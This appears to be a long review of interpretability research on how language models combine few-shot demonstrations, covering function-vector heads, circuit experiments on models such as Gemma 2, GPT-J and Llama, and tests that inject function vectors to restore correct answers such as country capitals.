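In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues divided their tasks into 17 that draw on stored knowledge, including capitals and currencies, and 16 that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech. Adding the top heads' outputs helped much more with the knowledge tasks. With the passage tasks, results fluctuated, and the Qwen2.5 transformer got worse. The two groups also had mostly different top heads in every model except Mamba. Function-vector heads may therefore matter more when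 the model has to recall the answer from its weights. But the knowledge tasks also include capitalising the first letter of a word, so the difference may instead be between mapping one short item to another and judging a whole passage.

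## How separate demonstrations combine into one signal

The model has to combine "Japan → Tokyo" and "Chile → Santiago" into one signal at the last arrow. The function-vector heads attend from that arrow to "Tokyo" and "Santiago". Because "Santiago" comes after the Japan pair, its vector can already contain information about that pair, and the vector at "Egypt" can draw on both pairs. Researchers have cut these connections to test which ones matter.

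### The parallel and contextualizing paths

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B combines separate demonstrations on five tasks: naming capitals, naming an athlete's sport, forming the past tense, capitalising words and copying words. Only the first two require facts about the world.

The researchers cut the connection from "Japan" to "Egypt", for example, by also running the model on a prompt with random words in place of the inputs and answers. Whenever the position of "Egypt" attended to the position of "Japan", they substituted what that position contained in the random prompt, in every layer and head at once. All other positions still received the real information about Japan.

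The *parallel path* processes each pair separately and then gathers the results. It consists of these connections:

- from each input to its own answer (Japan to Tokyo, Chile to Santiago)
- from each answer to the final arrow
- from the query, Egypt, to the final arrow

The *contextualizing path* lets earlier pairs alter later ones. It runs from each input to the next (Japan to Chile, Chile to Egypt) and from each answer to the next (Tokyo to Santiago).

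The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ten demonstrations, with the share of the intact model's accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Intact model | Parallel path only | Both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 (47%) | 80 (91%) |
| Athlete to sport | 91 | 80 (88%) | 87 (96%) |
| Present to past tense | 99 | 93 (94%) | 94 (95%) |
| Copying | 100 | 96 (96%) | 96 (96%) |
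| Capitalising | 99 | 55 (56%) | 94 (95%) |

The parallel path alone recovered less than half of the accuracy on capitals, and adding the contextualizing path recovered most of the rest. Accuracy on athletes' sports depended much less on the contextualizing path. Each figure comes from only 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap for capitals is far larger.

The gap shrinks in larger models. On the capitals task, the parallel path alone recovered 87% of the intact accuracy in Gemma 2 9B and 90% in the 27B version. But larger models still depend on links between demonstrations for some tasks. On the capitalising task, the parallel path alone gave only 16% correct answers in the 9B model and 34% in the 27B.

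The links between demonstrations operate mostly in the lower half of the network, and the connections to the final arrow mostly in the middle and upper layers. For each task, Bakalova and colleagues picked the ten heads with the highest indirect effect, called function-vector heads. These heads mostly carried information from the answers to the arrow, so they draw on demonstrations that have already influenced one another.

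### What travels along each path

The researchers then replaced the information on one connection at a time with information from other prompts. On the connections from the answers to the arrow, the model still named the right capital for the query when they substituted other correct pairs, such as "Montenegro → Podgorica", but it mostly failed when they substituted mismatched pairs, such as "France → London". These connections therefore carry the relation, and the model doesn't use them to learn which capitals appeared in the prompt.

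Naming an athlete's sport was an exception. Mismatching the pairs left accuracy above 90% of its previous level, as long as the inputs were still athletes and the answers were still sports. Few other relations connect an athlete with a sport, so the types alone may be enough to identify the task. A ranking of heads based on shuffled labels would work poorly for such a task, because the shuffled prompt already contains most of the information the model needs.

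When the task was to name a country's capital, the contextualizing path carried the types of the items (country and capital) instead of the relation between them. Accuracy fell when random words replaced the earlier countries or capitals, but not when other countries or capitals replaced them. When random words replaced the countries, the model often copied a word from the prompt instead of naming a capital.

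This path also changes the query's vector, which is one of the two ways a demonstration could affect recall. When that vector lost the information that the earlier inputs were countries, accuracy fell from 79% to 58% with three demonstrations and from 80% to 73% with ten. The results for a single demonstration are easier to interpret because the contextualizing path adds only one connection, from the demonstrated country to the query. Adding it raised accuracy from 23% to 46%, compared with 80% for the intact model.

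These paths are enough to recover most of the accuracy, but the intact model may use others. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the connections between inputs with connections from the demonstrated answers to later inputs, such as from "Tokyo" to "Egypt". With ten demonstrations, this worked about equally well (82% and 81%), so the relation itself could still reach the vector at "Egypt" through "Tokyo". The researchers chose the connections between inputs because they gave a simpler diagram.

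Another test examined how the heads choose where to attend. An attention head compares a *query vector* at the current position (not to be confused with the query in the prompt) with a *key vector* at each earlier position, and the match determines its attention weights. It copies a *value vector* from each position according to those weights. Replacing the query or key vectors on the connections to the arrow with ones from other country-capital prompts hardly changed accuracy. So for the Egypt prompt, the heads don't seem to look for a demonstrated country that resembles Egypt.

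### Adding the demonstrations together

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked whether the signal at the arrow is simply the sum of what each demonstration would contribute alone. They summed the outputs of the function-vector heads for one prompt at a time, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts. Next, they let the final arrow attend only to the query and a single demonstration, which gave a separate vector for each pair. They then looked for the weights that best reproduce the full vector:

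v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is the function vector of the whole prompt, vᵢ is the vector from demonstration i alone, and wᵢ is its weight. All prompts in a batch share the same weights, so w₂ applies to whichever demonstration comes second, not to a particular pair such as "Chile → Santiago".

A head's output is always a weighted sum over positions, but the attention weights depend on everything in the prompt. Adding one demonstration could therefore change how much all the others contribute, so a model that adds up a fixed contribution from each demonstration won't necessarily fit the output well.

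The weighted sum closely matched the real vector. In Gemma 2 2B, their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, and the sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation. The experiments covered three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) and three Llama 3 models (1B, 3B and 8B), with five ordinary tasks and five ambiguous ones. Three of the ordinary tasks are factual: capitals, athletes' sports and the countries where parks are located.

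When the researchers used single-demonstration vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80–0.85, but it fell to almost zero when they scrambled the vectors' dimensions. Much of the close fit therefore comes from what all demonstrations of a task share, which for capitals is presumably the relation and the type of answer. The rest depends on the specific pairs in the prompt.

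With 20 demonstrations, the fit for capitals was weaker, particularly in the 9B model, where the cosine similarity was 0.85. The weighted sum still produced correct answers in zero-shot prompts about as often as the real vector did, so the part it missed seems to have mattered little for the task. This result covers only the output of the function-vector heads, and later layers could still combine the demonstrations in more complicated ways.

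### When a demonstration fits two relations

If the vectors add up, a model could resolve an ambiguous prompt by giving some demonstrations more weight. Consider a prompt in which the choice of relation changes the answer:

Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Australia → Canberra, Turkey →

The first two pairs also fit "largest city", but the Australia pair fits only "capital", because Canberra is not the country's largest city. The answer should therefore be Ankara, not Istanbul.

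As an invented example, suppose that the vectors for Japan and Chile each point half towards "capital of" and half towards "largest city", while the vector for Australia points entirely towards "capital of". With equal weights, the sum contains twice as much of "capital of" as of "largest city". If Australia has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the ratio rises to four to one. The model can therefore strengthen the right relation in the sum by attending more to the Australia pair, without changing any of the three vectors.

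The experiments suggest that models do something like this, although none of the ambiguous tasks involves factual recall. One uses English verbs such as "put", whose past tense is the same as the present. The demonstration "put → put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying, while "make → made" fits only the past-tense task.

Bakalova and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ten demonstrations, seven of them ambiguous in this way. The intact model still got 95% of queries right, but the parallel path alone got 56%, mostly because it copied the query. On prompts without ambiguous verbs, the parallel path got 93%. Adding the links between neighbouring inputs and answers raised accuracy only to 68%, and adding more distant links and connections through the separators between inputs and answers raised it to 90%.

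In this 90% version, the researchers replaced the information the arrow received from the three unambiguous verbs with information from prompts that had no ambiguous verbs. The replacements showed the past tense just as clearly, but accuracy fell to 46%. The ambiguous verbs must therefore have changed the model's representations of the unambiguous ones in a way that made them more influential. Replacing what the arrow received from the seven ambiguous verbs made little difference, so those verbs didn't need to absorb the right task from the others.

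Wang and colleagues found a likely mechanism for this. Function-vector heads attended more to unambiguous demonstrations than to ambiguous ones, even when the demonstrations couldn't influence one another. This difference largely disappeared when the researchers gave the ambiguous demonstrations key vectors from unambiguous ones. It grew much larger when the demonstrations could influence one another. In one set of past-tense prompts, three of the ten verbs were unambiguous. Those three received 32% of the attention on demonstrations when the demonstrations were isolated from one another, and 61% when they weren't.

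The links between demonstrations could also improve the function vector by changing what the heads copy. To separate the two effects, the researchers took the query and key vectors from one run and the value vectors from another. They then measured how often the resulting function vector produced correct answers in zero-shot prompts. Let F(a, b) be this accuracy, where a is 1 if the query and key vectors come from a run with links between demonstrations and 0 if they come from a run without them, and b is the same for the value vectors. The contribution of attention is

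φ_QK = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

This averages the gain from changing attention first and the gain from changing it second. The contribution of the values, φ_V, follows in the same way. For example, suppose accuracy is 40% with neither change, 60% with only the attention changed, 45% with only the values changed, and 70% with both. Then attention contributes 22.5 points and the values 7.5, which together make up the gain of 30. (These numbers are also invented.)

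On ambiguous tasks, attention contributed at least five points in 146 of the 180 combinations of model, task, number of demonstrations and order, and the values did in 56. The values contributed that much without attention also doing so in only three cases. On ordinary tasks, attention contributed at least five points in 37 of 90 cases, the values did in 17, and neither did in 48.

This agrees with the finding that swapping key vectors between country-capital prompts makes no difference. All the pairs in such prompts show the same relation about equally well, so attending more to one pair than another would help little. The key vectors matter when some pairs reveal more about the relation than others.

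The weak effect on ordinary tasks is compatible with the large loss of accuracy on capitals when Bakalova and colleagues removed the contextualizing path, because the two papers measure different things. Wang and colleagues put the function vector into a new zero-shot prompt, so their test can't detect how the demonstrations change the vector at "Egypt". That change seems to be part of what Gemma 2 2B loses without the contextualizing path.

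### Retrieving an invented label

Many studies of in-context learning use tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that label sentences with invented words. "Foo" might follow descriptions of good experiences, and "bar" bad ones. After up to twelve demonstrations, the model has to label a new sentence. Its weights contain no link between "foo" and good experiences, so it can learn the link only from the prompt.

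The researchers traced this process in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, and identified three large groups of heads in Qwen3:

- About 20 *writers* in the middle layers attend from each label to the sentence before it and add the class of that sentence (good or bad) to the vector at the label.
- About 90 *readers* in the upper layers attend from the final arrow to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.
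- About two dozen *brakes* lower the score of whichever label appeared last.

The effects are measured on the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of one nat means that the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one. Changing the class of one demonstrated sentence in Qwen3 while keeping its label lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. The key vectors at the labels in the reader layers accounted for 2.35 nats of this drop, so the class of a sentence determines where the readers attend. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the model's preference, and 86% of this effect passed through the value vectors, so the label determines what the readers copy.

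Removing 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers barely changed it. Removing any single head lowered it by at most 0.14 nats. Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many readers because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. This limit isn't the whole explanation, because amplifying three readers didn't make up for removing another 17.

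Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, had proposed a similar division between attention and copying for the labels "foo" and "bar" in Llama 7B and GPT-J. But in their experiments, removing a few heads reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, which is below chance. They removed the six heads that promote "foo" when the answer was "foo", and the six that promote "bar" when it was "bar". In Llama, removing the "foo" heads also raised accuracy from 89.0% to 99.2% on prompts where the answer was "bar". Removing the heads therefore pushed the model towards the other label, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to match sentences.

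### Why recalling a fact is different

Retrieving a label and recalling a fact both begin with a vector that combines an input with its answer, such as a bad meal with "bar" or Japan with "Tokyo". But heads at the final arrow must take different information from that vector in the two tasks. A reader copies the label itself, so swapping "foo" and "bar" reverses the answer. If the heads in the Egypt prompt worked the same way, they would output Tokyo or Santiago. In country-capital prompts, replacing the information from "Japan → Tokyo" with that from another correct pair makes almost no difference.

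Attention also plays a different role in classification, where it has to pick out the demonstrations in the same class as the new sentence. In the Egypt prompt, every demonstration shows the same relation and none contains the right answer, so finding the best match wouldn't help.

Gao and Gao found another mechanism that could prevent wrong copying. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice, and this signal makes the readers attend to the labels. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The model answered with the right label in about 20% of cases with one demonstration per class, and in 96% with six. A list of countries and capitals contains no repeated answers, so the readers would probably stay mostly inactive. But the researchers didn't test such lists, and the mechanism varies between models. When no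 label repeated, Llama 3.2 still answered with one of the labels on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3.

### Order and recency

Later demonstrations tend to influence a model more than earlier ones, a pattern called *recency bias*. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in country-capital prompts when the demonstrations couldn't influence one another. In Gemma 2 2B with five demonstrations, the fitted weights rose steadily from 0.16 for the first to 0.31 for the last. When the demonstrations could influence one another, the second had the largest weight (0.36) and the last had 0.18.

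The attention weights changed in a similar way. With ten country-capital pairs, the heads' average attended position moved from 5.98 to 5.44. Perfectly even attention would give 5.5, so the links between demonstrations removed most of the recency bias in this task. In English-to-French translation, the shift was much smaller, from 6.04 to 5.91. The fitted weights for naming a park's country suggest that the bias increased, but one of the two published rows for that task is identical to a row for translation, so it probably contains an error.

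In label retrieval, the brakes counteract the bias of Qwen3's readers toward recent labels. Without the brakes, the model tended to choose whichever label came last. Removing 24 brakes also raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing random heads, so the brakes also weaken the model's preference for the right label. They don't fully correct the bias, since reordering the demonstrations still shifted the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts, although the average didn't change.

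Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to the positional information that attention heads use to compare tokens. Removing this information from the 12 heads they identified reduced the bias by only 17%, so most of the bias must have other causes or involve other heads.

Recency probably affects factual recall differently from how it affects a foo/bar prompt, where favouring the last label can directly produce a wrong answer. In the Egypt prompt, favouring the last demonstration, "Chile → Santiago", would only give more weight to a relation that the other pair also shows. Recency could matter for Turkey, where the position of "Australia → Canberra" might affect how strongly the prompt indicates "capital of".

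### When the labels have a meaning

Stored knowledge affects labelling when the labels are ordinary words. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals and food "animal" and "food", then swapped the labels so that the demonstrations contradicted the words' meanings. In Qwen3-4B, the margin for the label that fits the demonstrations was 5.40 nats with the normal labels and 0.35 nats with the swapped ones.

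From the two margins, the researchers calculated how much of the preference followed the demonstrations (R) and how much followed the meanings of the words (P):

R = (m_normal + m_exchanged) / 2

P = (m_normal − m_exchanged) / 2

This gives about 2.9 nats for R and 2.5 for P. The two parts were also similar in size in the other two models, so swapping the labels almost cancels the effect of the demonstrations in models this small.

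According to the paper, the readers and other heads in the circuit carry the part that follows the demonstrations, while the part that follows the meanings lies outside the circuit. The MLPs seem important for that second part. Removing all but a named group of late MLPs lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels, but by only 1.1 with invented ones. Even the part that follows the demonstrations required more heads when the labels were meaningful. In Qwen3, the heads identified with invented labels preserved only about a quarter of it, and recovering nearly all of it required 110 more heads.

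R measures how well a model follows pairings whose labels it can copy from the prompt, and P measures a preference that stays the same when the pairings are reversed. Factual recall doesn't correspond to either part, because recalling "Cairo" depends on the pairings, but the model can't copy the answer from the prompt.

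## Restoring correct answers by injecting a function vector

If demonstrations work mainly through a signal at the last arrow, a saved copy of that signal should have the same effect without the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues tested this with the function vectors built from their top-ranked heads. They ran a model on a prompt with shuffled demonstrations or none, added the task's vector at the final position, and checked whether the model now answered correctly.

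### The injection test

The intervention changes one vector after one layer:

hₗ′ = hₗ + vₜ

Here hₗ is the residual stream at the final position after layer ℓ, and vₜ is the function vector for task t. The remaining layers then run as usual. The researchers chose a layer about a third of the way up the network: layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. They put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer, so a zero-shot prompt for Egypt is "Q: Egypt" followed by an empty "A:".

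An answer counts as correct if the model's top prediction is the answer's first token. This is slightly lenient for capitals, since "San" would count for both San José and San Salvador.

Every query for a task gets the same vector. The country-capital vector is an average over prompts about many countries, so it can't indicate Egypt's capital. If the model answers "Cairo" with the vector injected, the link between Egypt and Cairo must have come from its weights.

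The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six main tasks.

| Model and prompt | Without vector | With vector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled | 39.1 | 90.8 | 85% |
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 5.5 | 57.5 | 55% |
| GPT-NeoX, shuffled | 32.5 | 90.7 | 86% |
| GPT-NeoX, zero-shot | 6.7 | 57.1 | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled | 52.3 | 96.5 | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 8.2 | 83.8 | 82% |

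The last column is the gain from the vector divided by the largest possible gain. For GPT-J on zero-shot prompts, this is (57.5 − 5.5) / (100 − 5.5), or 55%.

Todd and colleagues kept only the queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations, so the largest possible score is 100%. The last column therefore measures how much of the demonstrations' effect the vector reproduces on these queries. It doesn't show that the vector can bring out facts that demonstrations can't.

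Filtering the queries doesn't seem to inflate the vector's measured accuracy much. When Todd and colleagues included all queries, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with the vector fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks.

In all three models, the function vector closed less of the gap on zero-shot prompts than on shuffled ones. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the kind of answer, and they can still change the model's internal vector at "Egypt". Bakalova and colleagues found that this change matters for capitals in Gemma 2 2B. A function vector added at the final position can't reproduce it, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones.

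### Capitals and other facts

Only one of the six tasks, naming capitals, requires facts about the world. It had the highest accuracy in a breakdown by task. With the vector, the model answered 83.2% of zero-shot prompts correctly for capitals, compared with 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for past tenses. The paper doesn't name the model used for this breakdown, but the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens fits GPT-J or GPT-NeoX, not Llama 2.

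The evidence for other factual relations is less precise. Todd and colleagues plotted GPT-J's accuracy on 18 tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. They report similar results on most of them but name four on which the vector had little effect. One of the four, naming an athlete's sport, is a factual task.

This may be because they ranked heads using shuffled prompts. That method works poorly for this relation because a shuffled list of athletes and sports still shows the task, as Bakalova and colleagues found in Gemma.

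Todd and colleagues tested 34 additional tasks. With the vector injected, GPT-J averaged 46.1% on zero-shot prompts and Llama 2 70B averaged 74.2%. These averages are weak evidence about factual recall, because in most of the tasks the answer, such as the last item in a list, is already in the prompt.

### Using the whole state instead

Todd and colleagues first tried a simpler method that uses the whole residual stream instead of the outputs of selected heads. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the final position over few-shot prompts for one task, then added the average to a zero-shot run. When they added the antonym average at layer 12, GPT-J got 24.3% of antonyms right. Over the six tasks, this method reached 79.5% accuracy on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot ones, both well below the function vector's results.

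Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently studied whole states of this kind in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), using different models and tasks. Their *task vector* contains what all components have added through a given layer, while a function vector contains only what a few heads add.

The poor zero-shot result may be specific to adding whole states. The saved state and the new one both contain information about, for example, the "A:" at the end of the prompt, so adding them doubles whatever they share. Replacing the new state with the saved one would avoid this, so the experiment that gave 9.5% isn't a fair test of task vectors in general.

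Nadaf removed the shared part by subtraction:

v = mean(h after demonstrations) − mean(h without demonstrations)

Each average covers 15 prompts, and each prompt in the first group contains five demonstrations. Nadaf calls the result a function vector, although it is computed from whole states, without selecting attention heads. Nadaf multiplied it by a number between 0.5 and 5 before adding it.

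The table shows the percentage of correct capitals, averaged over eight wordings of the request.

| Model | Zero-shot | Five demonstrations | Zero-shot with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 84 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14 | 86 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 53 | 100 | 98.2 |

Two Mistral models reached only 18% and 10% with five demonstrations, and 24.0% and 26.5% with the vector. The figures in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the best layer and multiplier for each wording instead of settings fixed in advance.

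Nadaf's prompts all stated the relation, in forms such as "The capital of Egypt is", so the vector can't have helped mainly by supplying it. It more likely led the models to name the city straight away. Demonstrations had a similar effect on GPT-2 small, which without them often retrieved the capital but then produced a safe continuation such as "not".

### New formats and ordinary sentences

Function vectors can also improve accuracy on prompts formatted differently from those they came from. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts in the "Q:" and "A:" format and added them to GPT-J as it processed prompts in 20 other formats, including one with arrows. Average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled labels and from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts.

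The paper calls this similar to the results in the original format, but the scores with the vector are 15 to 18 points lower. The vectors clearly transfer to other formats, though the scores varied a lot between formats, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points on zero-shot prompts.

Nadaf's vectors lost less accuracy when the wording changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on capitals was 66.5% when the vector came from the same wording as the test prompt and 63.2% when it came from a different one. Across all 12 tasks, vectors transferred about as well between different styles, such as a question and a line of code, as within one style. But every prompt named the relation with a word such as "capital", so this was an easier test than transfer between formats that never state it.

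Todd and colleagues also inserted country names into ordinary sentences and had GPT-J generate ten more tokens. They added the country-capital vector at the end of the prompt and again at every generated token. The table shows how often the capital appeared in the continuation.

| Start of the sentence | Without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited X, and | 3.9% | 56.7% |
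| If you ever travel to X, you have to visit | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| When you think of X, | 7.4% | 72.4% |

For example, GPT-J continued "When you think of Egypt," with pyramids, mummies and the Nile. With the function vector injected, it wrote "you think of Cairo, the pyramids, and the Nile."

The experiment shows that the vector can introduce a relation into a text that doesn't mention it. These sentences contain no request for the capitals, so the low scores without the vector don't mean that GPT-J failed to recall them.

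The vectors can also encode more than the demonstrated task. With the English-French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated a word correctly and then wrote the rest of the passage in French, although the demonstrations contained only single words.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to build a vector for a new task from existing ones. Todd and colleagues gave models lists of countries, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and used three tasks: copy the first item, copy the last item, and give the capital of the first item. They combined the three vectors to get one for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item:

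v(last capital) = v(first capital) + v(last copy) − v(first copy)

Subtracting the "first copy" vector should remove the instruction to use the first item, and adding the "last copy" vector should supply the instruction to use the last one. For the list above, the model should then answer "Paris".

The researchers did the same for products and the companies that sell them. The table compares three ways of getting a model to do the new task. They didn't filter the queries here, so the scores include queries that the model gets wrong after ten demonstrations.

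| Task and model | Ten demonstrations | Vector extracted for the task | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last capital, GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Last capital, Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Last capital, Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Last company, GPT-J | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Last company, Llama 2 13B | 47% | 44% | 60% |
| Last company, Llama 2 70B | 49% | 34% | 34% |

GPT-J scored nearly twice as high on capitals with the combined vector as with ten demonstrations. It had evidently stored many capitals that it failed to give after the demonstrations, probably because it hadn't inferred which item in the list to use. So a vector can sometimes restore answers that demonstrations in the same format don't. The main test couldn't show this because of its filter.

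The method isn't reliable, though. On capitals, Llama 2 13B scored half as high with the combined vector as with the vector extracted for that task. On the corresponding tasks for antonyms and French translations, GPT-J scored only 7% and 6% with the combined vector, compared with 25% and 45% after demonstrations.

### Why the vector has to arrive early

The vector works best when added at early and middle layers. In GPT-J, its effect on zero-shot prompts drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the network. The drop comes at around layers 20–25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Adding the vector after the drop has almost no effect.

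Todd and colleagues infer that the function vector doesn't act on the output directly. It apparently needs later components to turn it into an answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a vector that only raised the scores of certain words should still do so when added near the end. In the Egypt prompt, the later components would include the heads that extract the capital from the residual stream at "Egypt". If the function vector is added after those heads have run, they can't use the relation it carries.

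By contrast, the MLP vector that Merullo and colleagues used to map countries to their capitals worked in the last quarter of GPT-2 Medium's layers. It may therefore act at a later stage of recall, closer to where the model chooses the final word.

The drop isn't conclusive by itself, because the residual stream usually grows in size from layer to layer, so the same vector makes a smaller relative change when added at later layers.

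Adding the whole vector at one layer is also artificial, because the selected heads are in different layers, such as layers 8 and 24 in GPT-J. The researchers also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. This worked about as well on most of the six tasks, so the main result doesn't depend on adding the whole vector at layer 9.

### What the vector's words explain

Decoding the country-capital vector with the logit lens gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid as the top five words. The vector could therefore work simply by making all capitals more likely, and the model's knowledge of Egypt would then make Cairo the most likely of them.

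To test this, Todd and colleagues searched for new vectors that decoded to nearly the same word probabilities as the original. One matched the original on its top 100 words, and another on the whole vocabulary. If the readable words explained the effect, these copies should have worked as well as the original.

On capitals, the original vector gave 83.2% correct answers, compared with 58.1% for the copy based on 100 words and 29.0% for the copy based on all words. On antonyms, the figures were 48.2%, 4.8% and 39.6%, in the same order. The original therefore carries information that isn't in its decoded words.

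But for capitals, the words explain more than this conclusion suggests. A vector built only to favour the right 100 words still produced the correct capital more than half the time, and no other task came close. This is some evidence that information about the form of the answer is often enough for "Egypt →". The results for the two copies varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points, so which one scored higher may be due to chance.

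The original vector also raised the scores of cities in the queried country. For Syria, it increased the log-probability of Damascus by 4.9, Raqqa by 4.1 and Aleppo by 3.8, compared with 2.2 for London and 2.1 for Paris. For South Africa, it increased the log-probability of the first token of Pretoria by 4.7, but also those of Johannesburg by 4.2 and Durban by 4.0.

So the vector favours capitals in general to some extent, but it favours cities in the right country much more. It distinguishes less clearly between a country's capital and its other cities. Two examples are too few to show whether this is typical, but they suggest that a vector from country-capital pairs might not reliably make the model answer Ankara rather than Istanbul.

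Antonyms provide a neater argument against treating function vectors as simple shifts between words. A single antonym vector works in both directions, turning "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". If it were simply a shift added to each word, adding it twice would bring back the original word, which is possible only if the vector is zero. This argument doesn't apply to capitals, because no one expects the same vector to turn Cairo back into Egypt.

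### Reading the answer after injection

If later layers turn the vector into an answer, the answer should become readable some layers after the injection. Nadaf compared the best layer for adding the vector with the layers where the right answer was readable with the logit lens. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best injection layer, averaged over the wordings, was about 5. The right capital did not appear among the lens's top ten words in at least 10% of cases until layer 30 of 32.

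This gap of more than 24 layers is consistent with the vector starting a long computation. However, the lens readings come from zero-shot runs without the vector, so they don't show how the injected vector develops.

In the original Llama 3.1 8B, the right capital appeared in the lens's top ten in at most 5.6% of zero-shot cases at any layer. That figure rose only to 7.8% when Nadaf applied the lens to runs with the vector, even though the vector produced 88% correct answers with the best wording. The paper concludes that the vector changes the answer through processes the lens can't detect.

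A difference in scoring may explain part of this result. An answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens test looked for one particular token at the first position. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's actual scores for the next token, so it should have found the capital there in most runs if the model had usually given it as the next word. The model may instead have written something like "the city of Cairo", or the test may have looked for the wrong version of the token, since many tokenizers treat "Cairo" with and without a preceding space as different tokens. The runs with the lens may also have used weaker settings for the vector.

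Nadaf also trained a small neural network to read the capital from the model's zero-shot states. For countries left out of its training, the right token was among its top ten predictions in 39.6% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a network trained on randomly reassigned capitals. The best result came from layer 2. This is weak evidence that the model had already retrieved the fact, or that the answer is present almost from the start in a form that the lens can't read. The network had no way to learn the token for a capital that never appeared in its training, so its successes probably came from capitals that share a first token with one in its training data.

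The lens results also differ between models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, injecting a vector for naming the colours of objects raised the share of readable answers from 1.2% to 91.8%.

### The heads that use the vector

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tests more directly whether the vector depends on later components. The model must complete the patterns ABA and ABB by copying the first or second word, so the task isn't factual.

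The experiment used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The vector for each pattern is the sum of the average outputs of 29 attention heads after ten demonstrations. The paper multiplies this sum by 25 and adds the result at layer 12 while the model processes a prompt with no demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1 | 11 |
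| Vector | 86 | 89 |
| Vector, seven rule heads removed | 65 | 89 |
| Vector, nine retrieval heads removed | 13 | 29 |

For both patterns, the vector depended much more on the retrieval heads, which fetch the word, than on the rule heads, which help work out the pattern. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy on ABA at 0.5%, so a strong disturbance at layer 12 isn't enough to produce the right answer.

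Another experiment in the paper shows that the retrieval heads aren't enough either. When their outputs from a ten-shot ABA prompt replaced those in a prompt without demonstrations, accuracy rose from 1% to 18%. Replacing the rule heads' outputs as well raised it to 56%. This suggests that the retrieval heads' outputs don't simply contain the finished answer, since the rule heads should then have added little.

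The comparison with Todd and colleagues is inexact because they added their vectors at normal strength, while this experiment multiplied the vector by 25. Removing the retrieval heads would probably also hurt ordinary few-shot performance, since the model has to retrieve the word whether it is given the vector or real demonstrations. The experiment shows that the vector can't bypass retrieval, but not that it depends on retrieval more than demonstrations do.

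The corresponding test for factual recall would be to inject the country-capital vector and remove the heads that extract the capital from the hidden state at "Egypt". If the injected vector only supplies the relation, the model should stop answering "Cairo". If the model still answered "Cairo", the injected vector would have to be retrieving the stored fact by another route, perhaps through the MLPs at the final position.

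## Replications, controls and failures of function vectors

Todd and colleagues restored much of the missing accuracy in a few models, but their method works less reliably across a wider range of models. Even when a vector raises accuracy, it may not encode the relation in the demonstrations.

### Results across 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested function vectors in 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It also tested task vectors in all of these except the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models. Only one of its 11 tasks, naming capitals, is factual. Eight are translation tasks, and the other two are producing antonyms and past tenses.

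For each model and task, they divided the model's accuracy on zero-shot prompts with the vector by its accuracy after five demonstrations. The table shows how many model-task pairs reached a given share of five-shot accuracy.

| Share of five-shot accuracy reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
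| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| At least 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

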